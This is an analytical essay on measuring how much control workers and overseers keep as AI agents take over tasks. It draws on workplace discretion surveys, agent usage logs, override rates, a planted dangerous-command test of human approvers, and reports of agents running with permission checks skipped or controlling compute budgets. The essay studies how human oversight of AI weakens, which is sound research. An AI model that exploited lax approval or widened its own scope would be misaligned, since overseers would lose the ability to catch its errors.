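The factory evidence suggests looking at how an organisation rearranges its work rather than at how many AI agents it buys. Powered machinery accounted for only a small part of the deskilling in the 1890s, and imaging technology did not determine what happened at Cabot Bank. A hospital that hands routine orders to an AI purchasing agent could then have its buyers spend their time negotiating with suppliers, or have them approve the agent's orders all day.

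When factories divided up the shoemaker's work, they had to create jobs for supervisors and inspectors, much as clients now hire freelancers to correct AI drafts.

The comparison with AI agents is weakest on planning, because some people still planned the work whenever earlier machines took over doing it. Factory owners and foremen decided how to divide the shoemaker's tasks, programmers wrote the tapes, and managers at Cabot designed the new jobs. An investigator could therefore find out who had gained control by asking who now gave the instructions. This method may not work when an AI agent does the planning.

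Autor and colleagues assumed that computers follow rules written by a programmer and get stuck when something unforeseen happens. People were therefore left to handle the exceptions, and the managers upstairs could build better jobs from that work. AI agents can handle many exceptions too, so managers may have less work to build such jobs from. Supervision was also long left to people. "Overseeing" was among the most common tasks that Atack and colleagues classed as impossible to mechanise in the nineteenth century, and they note that such work remained impossible to mechanise until the recent arrival of AI.

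Atack and colleagues suggest that AI, unlike steam power, may also reverse the division of labour, and so differ in which skills it makes worth learning. A factory gave each worker a small piece of the job, whereas an AI agent can carry out a long chain of tasks from beginning to end. The measure that worked best for the 1890s, the share of operations each worker was responsible for, would then be misleading. A person who oversees an agent through all 173 steps of making a shoe would be responsible for 100 percent of the operations, more than most craftsmen ever were, but might not understand any of them.

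Recording who has the right to program the machine is still useful, since somebody can usually edit an agent's instructions. But that right gives less control than it did in a machine shop, where a tape specified every movement of the cutting tool, so whoever wrote it decided the shape of the part. An instruction such as "find a reliable supplier" leaves the agent to decide what counts as reliable and where to look. An auditor would have to record which of these choices a person made.

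There is also much less time to collect the evidence. Hand methods survived in some places for decades after factories appeared, so Congress's investigators in the 1890s could still find people who remembered them. Their investigation took five years. A software update can change overnight what an AI agent decides, so an investigation that long would describe arrangements that had since changed many times. The hospital would do better to record who makes each purchasing decision before it installs the agent, and to update the record whenever the agent's permissions change.

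## What workers report about their own discretion

The hospital can record who decides what, but nobody keeps such a record for a whole economy. The closest substitute is to ask workers how much they decide. Researchers in Britain have done this since 1992 in the Skills and Employment Survey, which measures task discretion. This is a worker's influence over which tasks they do, how they do them, how hard they work and to what standard. The researchers found that British employees lost a lot of control over their work in three decades, mostly before AI was common. We can therefore use the survey to test whether such questions reveal a gradual loss of control early enough, and whether the answers show who or what gained it.

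### Four questions and a cut-off

Interviewers visit a random sample of workers at home and ask how much personal influence they have over how hard they work, what tasks they do, how they do them, and the quality standards they work to. The possible answers are "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not much" and "not much at all". In *What is Happening to Participation at Work?*, Gallie, Felstead and colleagues score these from 4 down to 1, average each worker's four scores and round the result. They class workers with a rounded score of 4 as having high discretion.

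This standard is demanding. Someone who answers "a great deal" to three questions and "not much at all" to the fourth averages 3.25, which rounds down to 3. A nurse who controls her effort, methods and standards but has no say in which patients she sees therefore wouldn't count as having high discretion. The average also doesn't show which kind of influence she lacks.

In an earlier report on the same survey, *Job Control in Britain*, Inanc, Felstead and colleagues used a looser standard. They scored answers from 0 to 3 and counted an average of 2, or "a fair amount", as high discretion. More than 60 percent of jobs met that standard in every round from 1992 to 2012, but only 44 percent met the stricter one in 2012. A reader comparing figures from the two reports could mistake the change of definition for a large drop in discretion.

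### Three decades of decline

The share of British employees with high discretion, measured by the stricter standard in every year, fell from 62 percent in 1992 to 34 percent in 2024. Duncan Gallie, one of the survey's directors, reported these figures in a 2025 article for IPA, an organisation that promotes employee involvement. The share fell sharply until 2001, stayed roughly level until 2012, when it was 44 percent, and then fell again.

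The change for each person was smaller than these figures suggest. Between 1992 and 2012, the average score fell from 2.44 to 2.19 on the 0-to-3 scale. Since the score averages four answers, this is equivalent to every employee moving down one step on one question, for example from "a great deal" of influence over their methods to "a fair amount". Few people would complain about a change that small, yet the share with high discretion fell by 18 percentage points.

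The scores that Inanc and colleagues give for each occupation show how widespread the first decline was.

| Occupation | 1992 | 2001 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 2.72 | 2.58 | 2.52 |
| Professionals | 2.56 | 2.23 | 2.23 |
| Associate professionals | 2.61 | 2.30 | 2.24 |
| Administrative and secretarial | 2.46 | 2.15 | 2.13 |
| Skilled trades | 2.38 | 2.18 | 2.24 |
| Personal service | 2.57 | 2.24 | 2.22 |
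| Sales | 2.31 | 1.95 | 2.07 |
| Operatives | 2.16 | 1.86 | 1.75 |
| Elementary occupations | 2.23 | 1.92 | 1.94 |
| All employees | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.19 |

Discretion fell in all nine occupational groups between 1992 and 2001, so a shift of employment towards jobs with less discretion can't explain the fall. Seven of the nine groups lost at least 0.30 points, while the overall average fell by only 0.26. Employment was probably shifting towards occupations with more discretion, which made the fall in the average slightly smaller.

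Later losses of discretion affected different groups of workers. From 2012 to 2017, the losses were worst in mid-skill jobs (such as administrative, skilled manual and personal service work) and among women working part-time. Gallie and colleagues found that from 2017 to 2024 discretion fell most sharply among associate professionals, a group that includes many technicians, and in caring and sales jobs. Women lost more than men, partly because more of them work in caring and sales.

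Teams do not seem to have gained the discretion that individual employees lost. Although 62 percent of employees worked in teams in 2024, Gallie reports that the share in teams with a significant say over their own tasks fell from 22 percent in 2017 to 15 percent. A shift of discretion from individuals to teams would have partly answered Adler's objection that autonomy is the wrong thing to measure when people work together.

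The fall since 2012 is too large to be sampling error. The researchers interviewed 3,200 people in 2012 and 2,824 in 2024, and chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 3 points between samples of that size. Refusals are a bigger worry, because 49 percent of the people selected took part in 2012 but only 32 percent did in 2024. For refusals to explain the whole fall from 44 to 34 percent, about 63 percent of the people who would once have taken part but now refused would need to have high discretion, compared with 34 percent of those who still answered. A difference that large is unlikely, especially as part of the fall came before 2017, when the survey that Felstead, Gallie and colleagues report in *Productivity in Britain* still had a response rate of 50 percent.

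### More meetings, less influence

Workers can also influence decisions that other people make about their jobs. The survey includes questions on whether management holds meetings where employees can express their views and how much say employees have in decisions that affect the way they work. In 2024, Gallie and colleagues found that 74 percent had such meetings, but only 28 percent had "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of say.

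How common meetings are has been a misleading guide to employees' influence, because the two have moved in opposite directions since 2012. Between 2012 and 2017 meetings became less common, but the share of employees with significant influence rose from 26 to 30 percent. Felstead and colleagues attribute this to the remaining meetings being more effective. Between 2017 and 2024 the share of employees with meetings rose from 65 to 74 percent, while influence fell.

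A likely reason, according to Gallie's article, is that about half of employees throughout the period saw these committees mainly as a way for management to pass information down. A hospital that sets up a staff forum on its purchasing agent could therefore increase formal participation without giving anyone influence over what the agent does. A better check would be to list the changes staff proposed in the forum last year and count how many the hospital made.

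### How a composite index can hide a loss

Eurofound, the European Union's agency for research on working life, surveyed 36,644 workers in 35 countries in 2024 for its European Working Conditions Survey. The survey's skills and discretion index combines questions about control with questions about training and learning. Eurofound (2025) reports that the index rose in the EU from the low fifties in 2010 to 62 out of 100 in 2024. Over the same period, workers became less likely to say that their employers consulted them, that they were involved in improving how their workplace ran, or that they could apply their own ideas.

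The index could rise without workers gaining discretion because it combines four parts: training, opportunities to learn on the job, decision latitude, and participation in the organisation's decisions. Suppose each part starts at 50 and counts equally. If training rises to 80 and learning to 70, while latitude stays at 50 and participation falls to 40, the index rises from 50 to 60. The workers know more but have less influence over how their employer uses that knowledge. Spenner distinguished complexity from autonomy so that a rise in one would not be mistaken for a rise in the other.

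Eurofound designed the index to describe job quality, and training does make a job better. Eurofound's *Trends in job quality* says the improvements in the index hide "some concerning developments", and its 2026 overview report, *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*, repeats the concern. But a reader who saw only the headline figure would conclude that discretion had improved.

Some items are especially unsuitable for detecting a loss of control to AI. The 2024 index rates a job more favourably if the worker uses a computer or smartphone at least a quarter of the time. If a buyer goes from telephoning suppliers to approving an agent's orders on a screen, the job's score on that item improves.

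Eurofound's most relevant questions ask whether workers can choose or change the order of their tasks, their methods and their speed, which is close to what the British survey measures. Eurofound changed the answer scale for 2024, so the new results can't be compared with the old ones to show a trend. The change came just as generative AI was entering workplaces, when a baseline would have been most useful.

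In 2024, 40 percent of employees in the EU said their employer always or mostly consulted them before setting their objectives, 41 percent said they were always or mostly involved in improving work processes, and 46 percent said they could influence decisions important for their work. These figures vary widely by sector. In transport, for example, 30 percent helped to improve work processes, compared with 55 percent in financial services.

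Employees have lost influence over the work itself but gained control over their hours. The share who could adapt their hours within limits rose from 16 percent in 2010 to 22 percent in 2024. A single question about "control at work" would combine these two trends, and an employee who now chooses when to start but no longer decides what to do might reasonably answer that nothing has changed.

### Whether AI is responsible

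AI can't have caused most of the British decline. The total fall between 1992 and 2024 was 28 percentage points, and 18 of those came by 2012, a decade before the release of ChatGPT. Gallie describes the fall from 2017 to 2024 as a nearly linear continuation of the trend since 2012, with no sign that it sped up.

Henseke, Davies and colleagues found in *What Drives AI and Robot Adoption?* that about a fifth of workers used software with AI. They used the same survey with an added online sample, 4,893 workers in all. The share rose from 15 percent in the third quarter of 2023 to 24 percent in the second quarter of 2024. Regular computer use grew much more slowly in the late 1980s, by about 2.5 points a year. The interviewers did not define AI, so some workers may have counted only chatbots and others any clever software.

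Losses of discretion don't match AI use well across occupations either. Nearly half of workers in the best-paid tenth of jobs used AI, compared with 15 percent in public services, yet caring jobs were among those that lost the most discretion. The decline in influence over organisational decisions fits the pattern of AI use better, since it was largest among managers, professionals and associate professionals. But Britain also left the EU and went through a pandemic between the two rounds, and two surveys seven years apart can't separate the effects of those events from the effects of AI.

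Comparing AI users with non-users is an unreliable alternative. AI users tend to have senior, well-paid jobs that already came with more discretion, so AI could appear to increase autonomy even if it slightly reduced it for everyone who used it. Eurofound's *New technologies reshaping work, not destroying jobs* finds that people who use generative AI report less monotonous work and are more likely to assess the quality of their own work, but this comparison has the same problem.

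Assessing quality is also an ambiguous sign of control. It may mean that a professional sets her own standards, which the British survey rightly counts as discretion, but it may also describe the work of Rajpal's freelancers, who spend the day checking text that a machine wrote to a client's specification.

The effect on workers' discretion probably depends on what the software does. Eurofound warns that algorithmic management, in which software allocates or monitors work, can reduce workers' sense of agency. According to EU Reporter, a study for the European Trade Union Institute also found that some workers were losing autonomy because of digitalisation, as gig workers do. The study surveyed people by telephone in all EU countries. It can't establish that digital tools caused the loss of autonomy without following the same people over time.

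Longitudinal studies can track change better because they question the same people repeatedly. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) used a Gallup panel of more than 30,000 American employees between 2023 and the first quarter of 2026. Frequent AI use rose from under 10 percent of employees to over 27 percent, mostly after 2024, as occasional users became frequent ones. The paper focuses on engagement and burnout, so it doesn't establish what happened to employees' discretion over their tasks.

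The effect of AI seems to depend on the employer. Frequent users at organisations without a clear AI strategy reported more burnout, by about 0.12 standard deviations, and no more engagement. Where employees thought the strategy was clear, frequent users reported higher engagement and most of the extra burnout disappeared. An average over all workplaces could therefore show little change in discretion even if discretion was rising in some and falling in others.

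When Makridis compared different people, the association between frequent AI use and engagement was 0.213 standard deviations stronger with a clear strategy. That difference shrank by about 70 percent, to 0.064, when he compared the same people over time. Studies that link AI use to autonomy at a single point in time may be just as misleading.

Engagement is also a poor measure of discretion. The machinists Burawoy studied enjoyed their shop-floor game but had no say in the quotas. A convincing study would ask the same employees the four British questions before and after their employer introduced an AI agent, and would also ask similar employees whose employer had not yet introduced one.

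### How well the surveys would work as alarms

The four questions do well on the first criterion for a good indicator because they measure influence rather than use. A national survey is also hard to manipulate, since an employer gains nothing by influencing a few anonymous answers. But a company that tied managers' bonuses to its own staff survey would soon get more favorable answers without giving anyone more discretion.

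The survey's main weakness is that it is infrequent. The British researchers ran it in 1992, 1997, 2001, 2006, 2012, 2017 and 2024. The hospital's whole transition, from reading drafts to letting the agent choose suppliers, would fit between two rounds. The 2024 results describe work before AI agents were common, and if the next gap is also five to seven years, the next results will describe work in about 2029 to 2031.

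Even frequent survey rounds may not lead to action, as the 1990s show. By 1997 the average score for task discretion had already fallen from 2.44 to 2.27, about two thirds of the decade's loss. Gallie and two colleagues published a journal article on changing task discretion in 2004, three years after the decline ended. Employees had still not regained the discretion they lost when the next decline began.

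National samples are also too small to show a loss of discretion in a single occupation. If 5 percent of the 2,824 people interviewed in 2024 worked in purchasing, the sample would include about 140 buyers. Between two rounds with that many buyers each, the share with high discretion could differ by about 11 points by chance. The survey might therefore miss a loss of discretion among buyers as large as the one across the whole workforce between 2012 and 2024.

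More frequent interviews with the same people would help with both problems. Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024 follow-up surveys* describes two short online surveys of people who took part in 2024, one in November 2025 and the other in January and February 2026. Online surveys are cheaper than home visits, but people may answer differently on a screen than to an interviewer. Eurofound is preparing to move the main survey online too, and *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*, a report by the German social science institute GESIS, describes tests of whether the answers would remain comparable. Gallie and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the online interviews out of their trends.

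Workers may also get used to having less discretion, in which case the surveys understate the loss. Respondents decide for themselves what "a great deal" of influence means, and someone who has spent two years approving an agent's orders may come to think of approval as influence. New employees, as Braverman noticed, have no earlier way of working to compare with their own.

Expectations could also bias the results in the opposite direction. British workers became better educated, and educated people may expect more say and be less satisfied with what they have. Between 1992 and 2012, the average score fell by 0.32 among employees with A-levels, the main British school-leaving qualification, and by 0.21 among those without. The larger fall among the better educated fits this explanation, but it could also mean that managers took more decisions away from skilled staff. Concrete questions would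 help settle this, because a buyer's expectations affect her answer less when she is asked whether she chose the supplier for her last order than when she is asked whether she has "a fair amount" of influence.

These surveys leave out people who have lost their jobs. This has probably not distorted the British results much so far. Henseke and colleagues found that workers whose workplaces had introduced new technology were nearly 20 percent more likely to report job cuts in 2017, but that the link had almost disappeared by 2024, though it could return. The trends also leave out the self-employed, so they would not show a loss of control among freelancers who correct AI drafts. Researchers could reduce both gaps by asking earlier participants who have left their jobs what they used to decide, and by publishing separate figures for the self-employed.

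### Who decides instead

When a worker reports less influence, the British questions don't show who gained it. A buyer who no longer chooses suppliers would give the same answers whether her director, a software company or the agent now chooses them.

In Eurofound's *A new world of work*, 16 percent of the European workers surveyed say that a computer program allocates their tasks, 17 percent say that one monitors their performance, and 10 percent say that one determines when they work. In financial services, about a third report automated allocation and a similar share report automated monitoring. Among the 26 percent of workers for whom a program determines some part of their work, just over half say there is a clear procedure for raising a disagreement.

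These answers still don't distinguish control by machines from control by managers. A program that assigns shifts may apply a rule that a manager wrote and could easily change, or it may make choices that nobody at the company can predict. A complaints procedure doesn't show that managers are in control either, since complaints may never change a decision.

*Pretesting of special module on ICT at work, working conditions* describes another possible model, a question that GESIS tested for an EU survey module. It asked whether, over the past 12 months, using computers had increased or reduced workers' freedom to organise their own tasks. This links technology to autonomy directly, but workers have to judge the cause themselves, which is hard if their manager introduced new software and new rules in the same month.

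Two additional questions could find out who decides without asking workers to explain why:

1. "Think about the last piece of work you finished. Who or what made most of the choices about how to do it?" The answers would be: I did; my team; a manager; a client or customer; an AI system or other computer program; I don't know.
2. "If you had wanted to change one of those choices before you finished, who could have changed it?" Respondents could pick several answers: I could; a manager; someone else in my organisation; someone outside it, such as a client or software company; nobody; I don't know.

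The two questions are about who made the choices and who could have changed them, not about a general feeling of control, so people who have grown used to having less control should find the loss harder to overlook. Together, the answers also distinguish kinds of delegation that would look the same in figures on AI use. If a buyer says the AI made the choices but she could have changed them, she has delegated the work and kept her authority over it. If only someone else could have changed them, her answer shows who now has that authority, much like the test of who could change the hospital's ordering. The worrying answer is that an AI system made the choices and nobody could have changed them, or that the buyer doesn't know who could.

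That last combination should be rare now, which makes it a promising leading indicator. In a sample of 2,824, a share of 3 percent would have a margin of error of about 0.6 points, so researchers could detect a rise from 1 to 3 percent of the workforce long before most people had experienced such a loss. They would need to measure a baseline soon and keep the question wording and answer scale the same in later surveys.

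Researchers should also test the questions first, because people may not know that their software contains AI or who can change its settings. A buyer might answer "a manager" only because she assumes managers can change anything. Researchers could check a sample of answers by asking each named manager to make a small change and seeing whether the system follows it.

Even with both questions, a survey would still not measure influence that people don't notice. Most of the analysts in Herdagdelen and colleagues' experiment would probably have answered "I did" to the first question and "I could" to the second, although their choices mostly followed the agent's preferences. The second answer would have been true, since nothing stopped them from choosing the other option.

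## What usage data show about delegation and checking

A survey can miss a loss of influence that workers haven't noticed, but their software may have recorded it. If the hospital's buyer stops reading drafts, she may still feel that she decides what the hospital buys, but the log shows how quickly she approved each order and when she last changed one. Companies that run AI agents hold such logs for very large numbers of users, and some have begun to publish summaries.

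### Anthropic's study of agent autonomy

The most detailed early figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which draws on two sources. The first is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. The second is a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a program or sending a message) from agents that thousands of customers had built on Anthropic's models. This sample covered a wider range of work, but the researchers could see each action only in isolation. Privacy constraints kept them from reading the data themselves, so Claude classified what people and agents were doing.

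The study's best-known result is about the length of Claude Code's turns. A turn is the time Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The median stayed at about 45 seconds, so typical use hardly changed. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that this was partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February, and partly because people came back from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

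Turn length is a weak measure of control even without these shifts. A faster model shortens turns by finishing the same job sooner, but the user has given up just as much control. And a user who lets an agent run for 45 minutes may later check everything it did.

Claude Code at the time asked the user before each action by default, but users could have every action approved automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with around 750 did it in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. If so, they have changed how they exercise control without giving it up.

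This is plausible, but less supervision could produce the same figures. Interruptions per turn rose by a factor of 1.8, so if experienced users' turns contained more than 1.8 times as many actions, those users were interrupting less often per action. New users can also refuse an action when Claude asks for approval, so they have less need to interrupt. A fair comparison would add refusals to interruptions and divide by the number of actions.

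It is also unclear how much individual users changed. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

For the customers' agents, Anthropic estimated that 73 percent of tool calls had a human in the loop in some way and only 0.8 percent of actions were irreversible. The first number is probably too high. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes found a human where there was none, for example because the agent was moderating a message that a person had written. But some customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. The sample also gives more weight to agents that work in many small steps,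 as coding agents do, and software engineering made up nearly half of it.

People took part in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67 percent on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them, but the lower rate means people were least involved where the agent had the most choices to make. A single average across all tasks doesn't show this difference.

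### Later figures from developers

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, June 2026) examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and credited each to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Most users had therefore delegated operational control and kept most of the higher-level control.

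The study also supports the view that people can delegate heavily and still keep effective control. Each instruction from users who showed expert knowledge of their subject led to about 12 actions, compared with five for novices. Sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passed tests, 28 to 33 percent of the time for users rated intermediate or higher, compared with 15 percent for novices. These comparisons adjust for the kind and value of the work, but people who write clear instructions may look more expert partly because their sessions go well.

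The share of planning decisions made by users would be a good indicator if Anthropic published it regularly. A fall from 70 to 50 percent would suggest that users were losing the more important kind of control, regardless of the volume of use. But the indicator could miss agenda control. In the February study, Claude's most common reason for stopping, at 35 percent of stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches it had proposed. A classifier may count those choices as the user's decisions.

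In August, Anthropic changed the default that had shaped its earlier figures. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on most plans would no longer ask the user to approve each action. An AI classifier would instead check the actions and block those it judged dangerous. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports nine times as much work between interruptions as under the previous default. Most users had probably just left the new setting alone, and the increase does not mean they had become nine times as trusting. Anyone who reads a log as a record of people's choices therefore needs to know when the software's defaults changed.

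Google's figures show that measures of AI use and human involvement can differ widely. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 25 percent in October 2024, and that developers then reviewed it. In October 2026, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that about 88 percent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise finds that AI is automating some parts of AI research while humans remain involved.

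The other 12 percent is the more useful number to follow, because it counts changes that went ahead without anyone's direction. "Steer or contribute" is a broad category that could cover both an engineer who redesigned the change and one who typed a single line asking for it, so the 88 percent could hold steady for years while each person's contribution shrank.

### Delegation outside software

Developers' logs mostly cover programmers, whose work is unusually easy to test. *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (Epoch AI, 2026) covers a wider group. In July 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed American adults about ten common office tasks. Twenty percent said that AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The margin of error for the whole sample is 3 percentage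 points (Ipsos, 2026). Data analysis had moved to AI most often, for about 7 percent of respondents.

This shows more than a count of AI users would, because it identifies whose work the AI took over. It doesn't show that the respondents lost control. A manager who used to send spreadsheets to an analyst and now gives them to an AI has delegated the work all along. She may even have more say over the result now, because she can ask for ten versions. But the analyst has lost the task and whatever influence came with it.

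The survey also asked how much people changed what the AI produced. Respondents used 66 percent of outputs unchanged or with minor edits, including 6 percent with no changes at all, and heavily reworked or mostly redid 5 percent. Most outputs were edited at least slightly, so someone had usually opened them. Epoch AI warns that the amount of editing is not a direct measure of quality. It is also not a direct measure of checking, because a person can fix a comma without checking the numbers.

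Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) begins a monthly series, which could give much earlier warning than a survey conducted every five to seven years. Epoch AI surveyed 2,015 adults for the first wave in October. It had changed the wording of several questions since July, including the scale for how many days people used AI, so the new series can't simply extend the old one. If about 1,250 respondents in each wave have jobs, a share near 20 percent of that group could move by about 3 points between months by chance. Establishing a trend would therefore take several months, which is still fast. Monthly answers to July's questions on delegation and editing would be more informative about control than the number of days people use AI.

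Interviews and company visits can show what people do once an AI has taken over a task. *Humans in the Loop* (2026), an MIT study of more than twenty companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing, found that professional and technical workers increasingly do supervisory control, overseeing an automated process and stepping in when needed instead of doing the work by hand. Pilots and power plant operators have worked this way for decades, but it is new to many people in law and medicine.

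Some of these jobs involved reading machine-written text all day, while others involved interpreting results and tracking down problems, which took more skill and was more engaging. Employees often had considerable freedom in how they used the tools, and companies with similar tools deployed them differently. Cabot Bank likewise ended up with two kinds of job from one technology. The MIT study covers too few companies to show how common each kind of job is becoming. But it suggests that "a human in the loop" could describe almost any amount of control, so an auditor needs to find out whether the human catches mistakes.

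### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

The override rate, the share of AI outputs that a human rejects or changes, looks like the obvious way to find out. If people override the AI less and less, perhaps they have stopped checking. But an AI that makes fewer mistakes also gives people less to override. In the simplest case, where people reject only outputs that are wrong:

Override rate = the AI's error rate × the share of errors people catch

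Suppose 10 percent of the purchasing agent's orders contain an error and the buyer catches 80 percent of them, so she overrides 8 percent of orders. A year later, she overrides 1.6 percent. The drop could have happened in at least two ways.

| | Orders with an error | Errors the buyer catches | Override rate | Errors that get through, per 1,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10% | 80% | 8% | 20 |
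| A year later, if the agent improved | 2% | 80% | 1.6% | 4 |
| A year later, if the buyer checks less well | 10% | 16% | 1.6% | 84 |

If the agent improved, a fifth as many errors reach the hospital as before, but if the buyer's checking got worse, four times as many do. The override rate is the same in both cases, so no amount of override data would distinguish them.

In Anthropic's internal data, employee interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The drop alone doesn't show whether employees were rubber-stamping the work or the agent had improved. Improvement is the more likely explanation, because Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months. The evidence would be stronger if someone other than Claude had judged which tasks succeeded.

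Real overrides are messier than the formula, because people also reject outputs that contain no error. Only 32 percent of the interruptions in the February study were to supply missing technical context or corrections. In other cases Claude was slow or doing too much, or the user had enough help already, wanted to take the next step personally or had changed the requirements. With e for the error rate, c for the share of errors people catch and f for the share of sound outputs they reject anyway, the formula becomes:

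Override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

If a buyer rejects 1.6 percent of orders at random, without reading them, her c and f are both 1.6 percent. Her override rate is also 1.6 percent, no matter how many errors the agent makes.

Comparisons between kinds of decision are ambiguous in the same way. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of Claude's requests to take an action but reject 39 percent of its plans. The company thinks many people approve actions by reflex and check plans more carefully. That is probably right, but Claude's plans may also be wrong, or unwanted, more often than its individual actions.

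The override rate is a poor indicator of control. It depends on both the quality of the AI and the attention of the person, and it doesn't show who gained influence when the person lost it. It is also easy to manipulate, since a buyer with a quota of overrides to meet can reject orders that don't matter.

### Planting known errors

An organisation can separate the two explanations by planting errors and measuring the share that people catch. The buyer's catch rate on planted errors is an estimate of c. Suppose she overrides 1.6 percent of real orders and rarely rejects sound ones. If she catches 80 percent of the planted errors, the agent's error rate is about 2 percent. If she catches 16 percent, it is about 10 percent. Airports similarly test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of ordinary bags.

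Anthropic published a large test of this kind for coding agents in August. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would have run even if the tester had approved it. The request was refused by 143 testers (13.6 percent).

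Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier prompts. Each tester met only one planted command, so this compares different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Even so, a hospital should spread its planted errors over the whole day, because a morning test could make the checking look much better than it is by late afternoon.

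The result may not carry over to ordinary work. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command. On the other hand, they knew someone was evaluating them, though not what the test was about, and this could have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it used the figures to argue for replacing most human approvals with its automated check, which it says caught far more of the same commands. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirming actions and stop being a reliable safeguard, but he wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

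The test also shows why the simple formula can mislead. Users reject 3 percent of permission requests. If people catch 13.6 percent of dangerous commands and reject nothing else, then 3 ÷ 13.6, or about 22 percent, of all commands would have to be dangerous. That share is implausibly high, so most rejections must be of harmless commands that the user didn't want. Someone who rejected 13.6 percent of all requests at random would have caught as many of the planted commands as the testers did, so an auditor also has to measure how often people reject sound outputs.

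A few planted errors are enough to detect a collapse in checking. A buyer who catches 80 percent of errors should find about eight out of ten, while one who catches 16 percent should find one or two. The hospital would need more planted errors to detect a smaller change, roughly 80 in each period for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 60 percent. If the agent produced 300 orders a day and the hospital planted an error in one order out of 200, each period would last about eleven weeks.

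The hospital also has to plant realistic errors. An order for 10,000 wheelchairs is so obviously wrong that catching it shows only that the buyer is paying minimal attention. A more realistic error would be a supplier whose licence has lapsed, along with the agent's usual confident explanation of why it is the best choice. The explanation is needed to test whether the buyer will follow an agent that argues well for its preferred option, as the analysts in Herdagdelen and colleagues' experiment did. Somebody must also stop a planted order before it reaches a supplier, just as the vendor made sure that no dangerous command could run.

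Planted errors are a good early measure of control because a hospital can repeat the test every month and see checking get worse before a real error does serious damage. They don't show whether the agent, its vendor or the director gained the influence that the buyer lost. They become less useful if managers' bonuses depend on the results. A manager could plant only obvious errors or tell the buyers which week to be careful, and buyers could raise their catch rate by rejecting everything unusual. An outside auditor could prevent some of this by writing the errors and also planting a few orders that look strange but are sound, to see whether buyers reject those too.

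Where planting errors would be too risky, the hospital could have a second reviewer thoroughly re-check a random sample of approved orders. In the example with a 1.6 percent override rate, a reviewer who examined 200 approved orders would find about one error if the agent had improved, and about 17 if the buyer had stopped checking properly. This method uses real errors, so nobody has to invent realistic ones. But it works only if the second reviewer catches what the buyer missed, which is doubtful if both rely on the same AI for help.

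### Review time and scope of authority

Planting errors in AI work shows how well people check it, and two records that are easier to collect can help explain the result. One is the time people spend on each decision. AI produces work faster than people can examine it. Boonstra (2026), an engineer at Google Cloud, describes how the bottleneck in her team's software work moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it.

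In the Anthropic study of expertise, Claude wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn, and a typical session had about four turns. Reading 2,400 words takes ten minutes at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute. A user doesn't need to read everything, especially if the code passes its tests, but a user who sends the next instruction after thirty seconds has read very little of the output.

Counting the decisions made in less time than it would take to read the material is better than averaging review times. If a buyer studies one order for an hour and approves sixty others in seconds, the average can still look adequate. Review times don't show who gained control, however, and they can fall for good reasons, such as a clearer summary.

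Review time is also easy to manipulate. A vendor could disable the "approve" button for thirty seconds, which would lengthen reviews without making anyone read. It could also cut details that buyers need from the summary, so that they appear to have had plenty of time to read it. Comparing review times with the share of planted errors that buyers catch would expose both tricks, because buyers would still miss errors even when they seemed to have spent enough time.

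An agent's scope of authority is the set of things it may do without asking anyone. For the hospital's agent, this would include the spending limit, the kinds of goods it may order and whether it may choose suppliers. A record of the scope, like the rule about who may edit a machine tool's programs, can show a delegation on the day it happens, who granted it and who can withdraw it.

Anthropic's figures on permissions suggest how fast the scope of delegation can widen, which a count of the code an agent writes would not show. In June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run some commands without asking, and that share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skipped all permission checks.

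A hospital should worry most about widening an agent's scope when the catch rate on planted errors is falling. Wider scope is also a concern when it gives the agent control of resources it could use to do more on its own. For example, Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, reports that agents at Google DeepMind now control part of the company's computing budget and use it to run experiments for the next Gemini model. The company has not said how large that part is. A count of code changes that needed a human might not show such a transfer of control.

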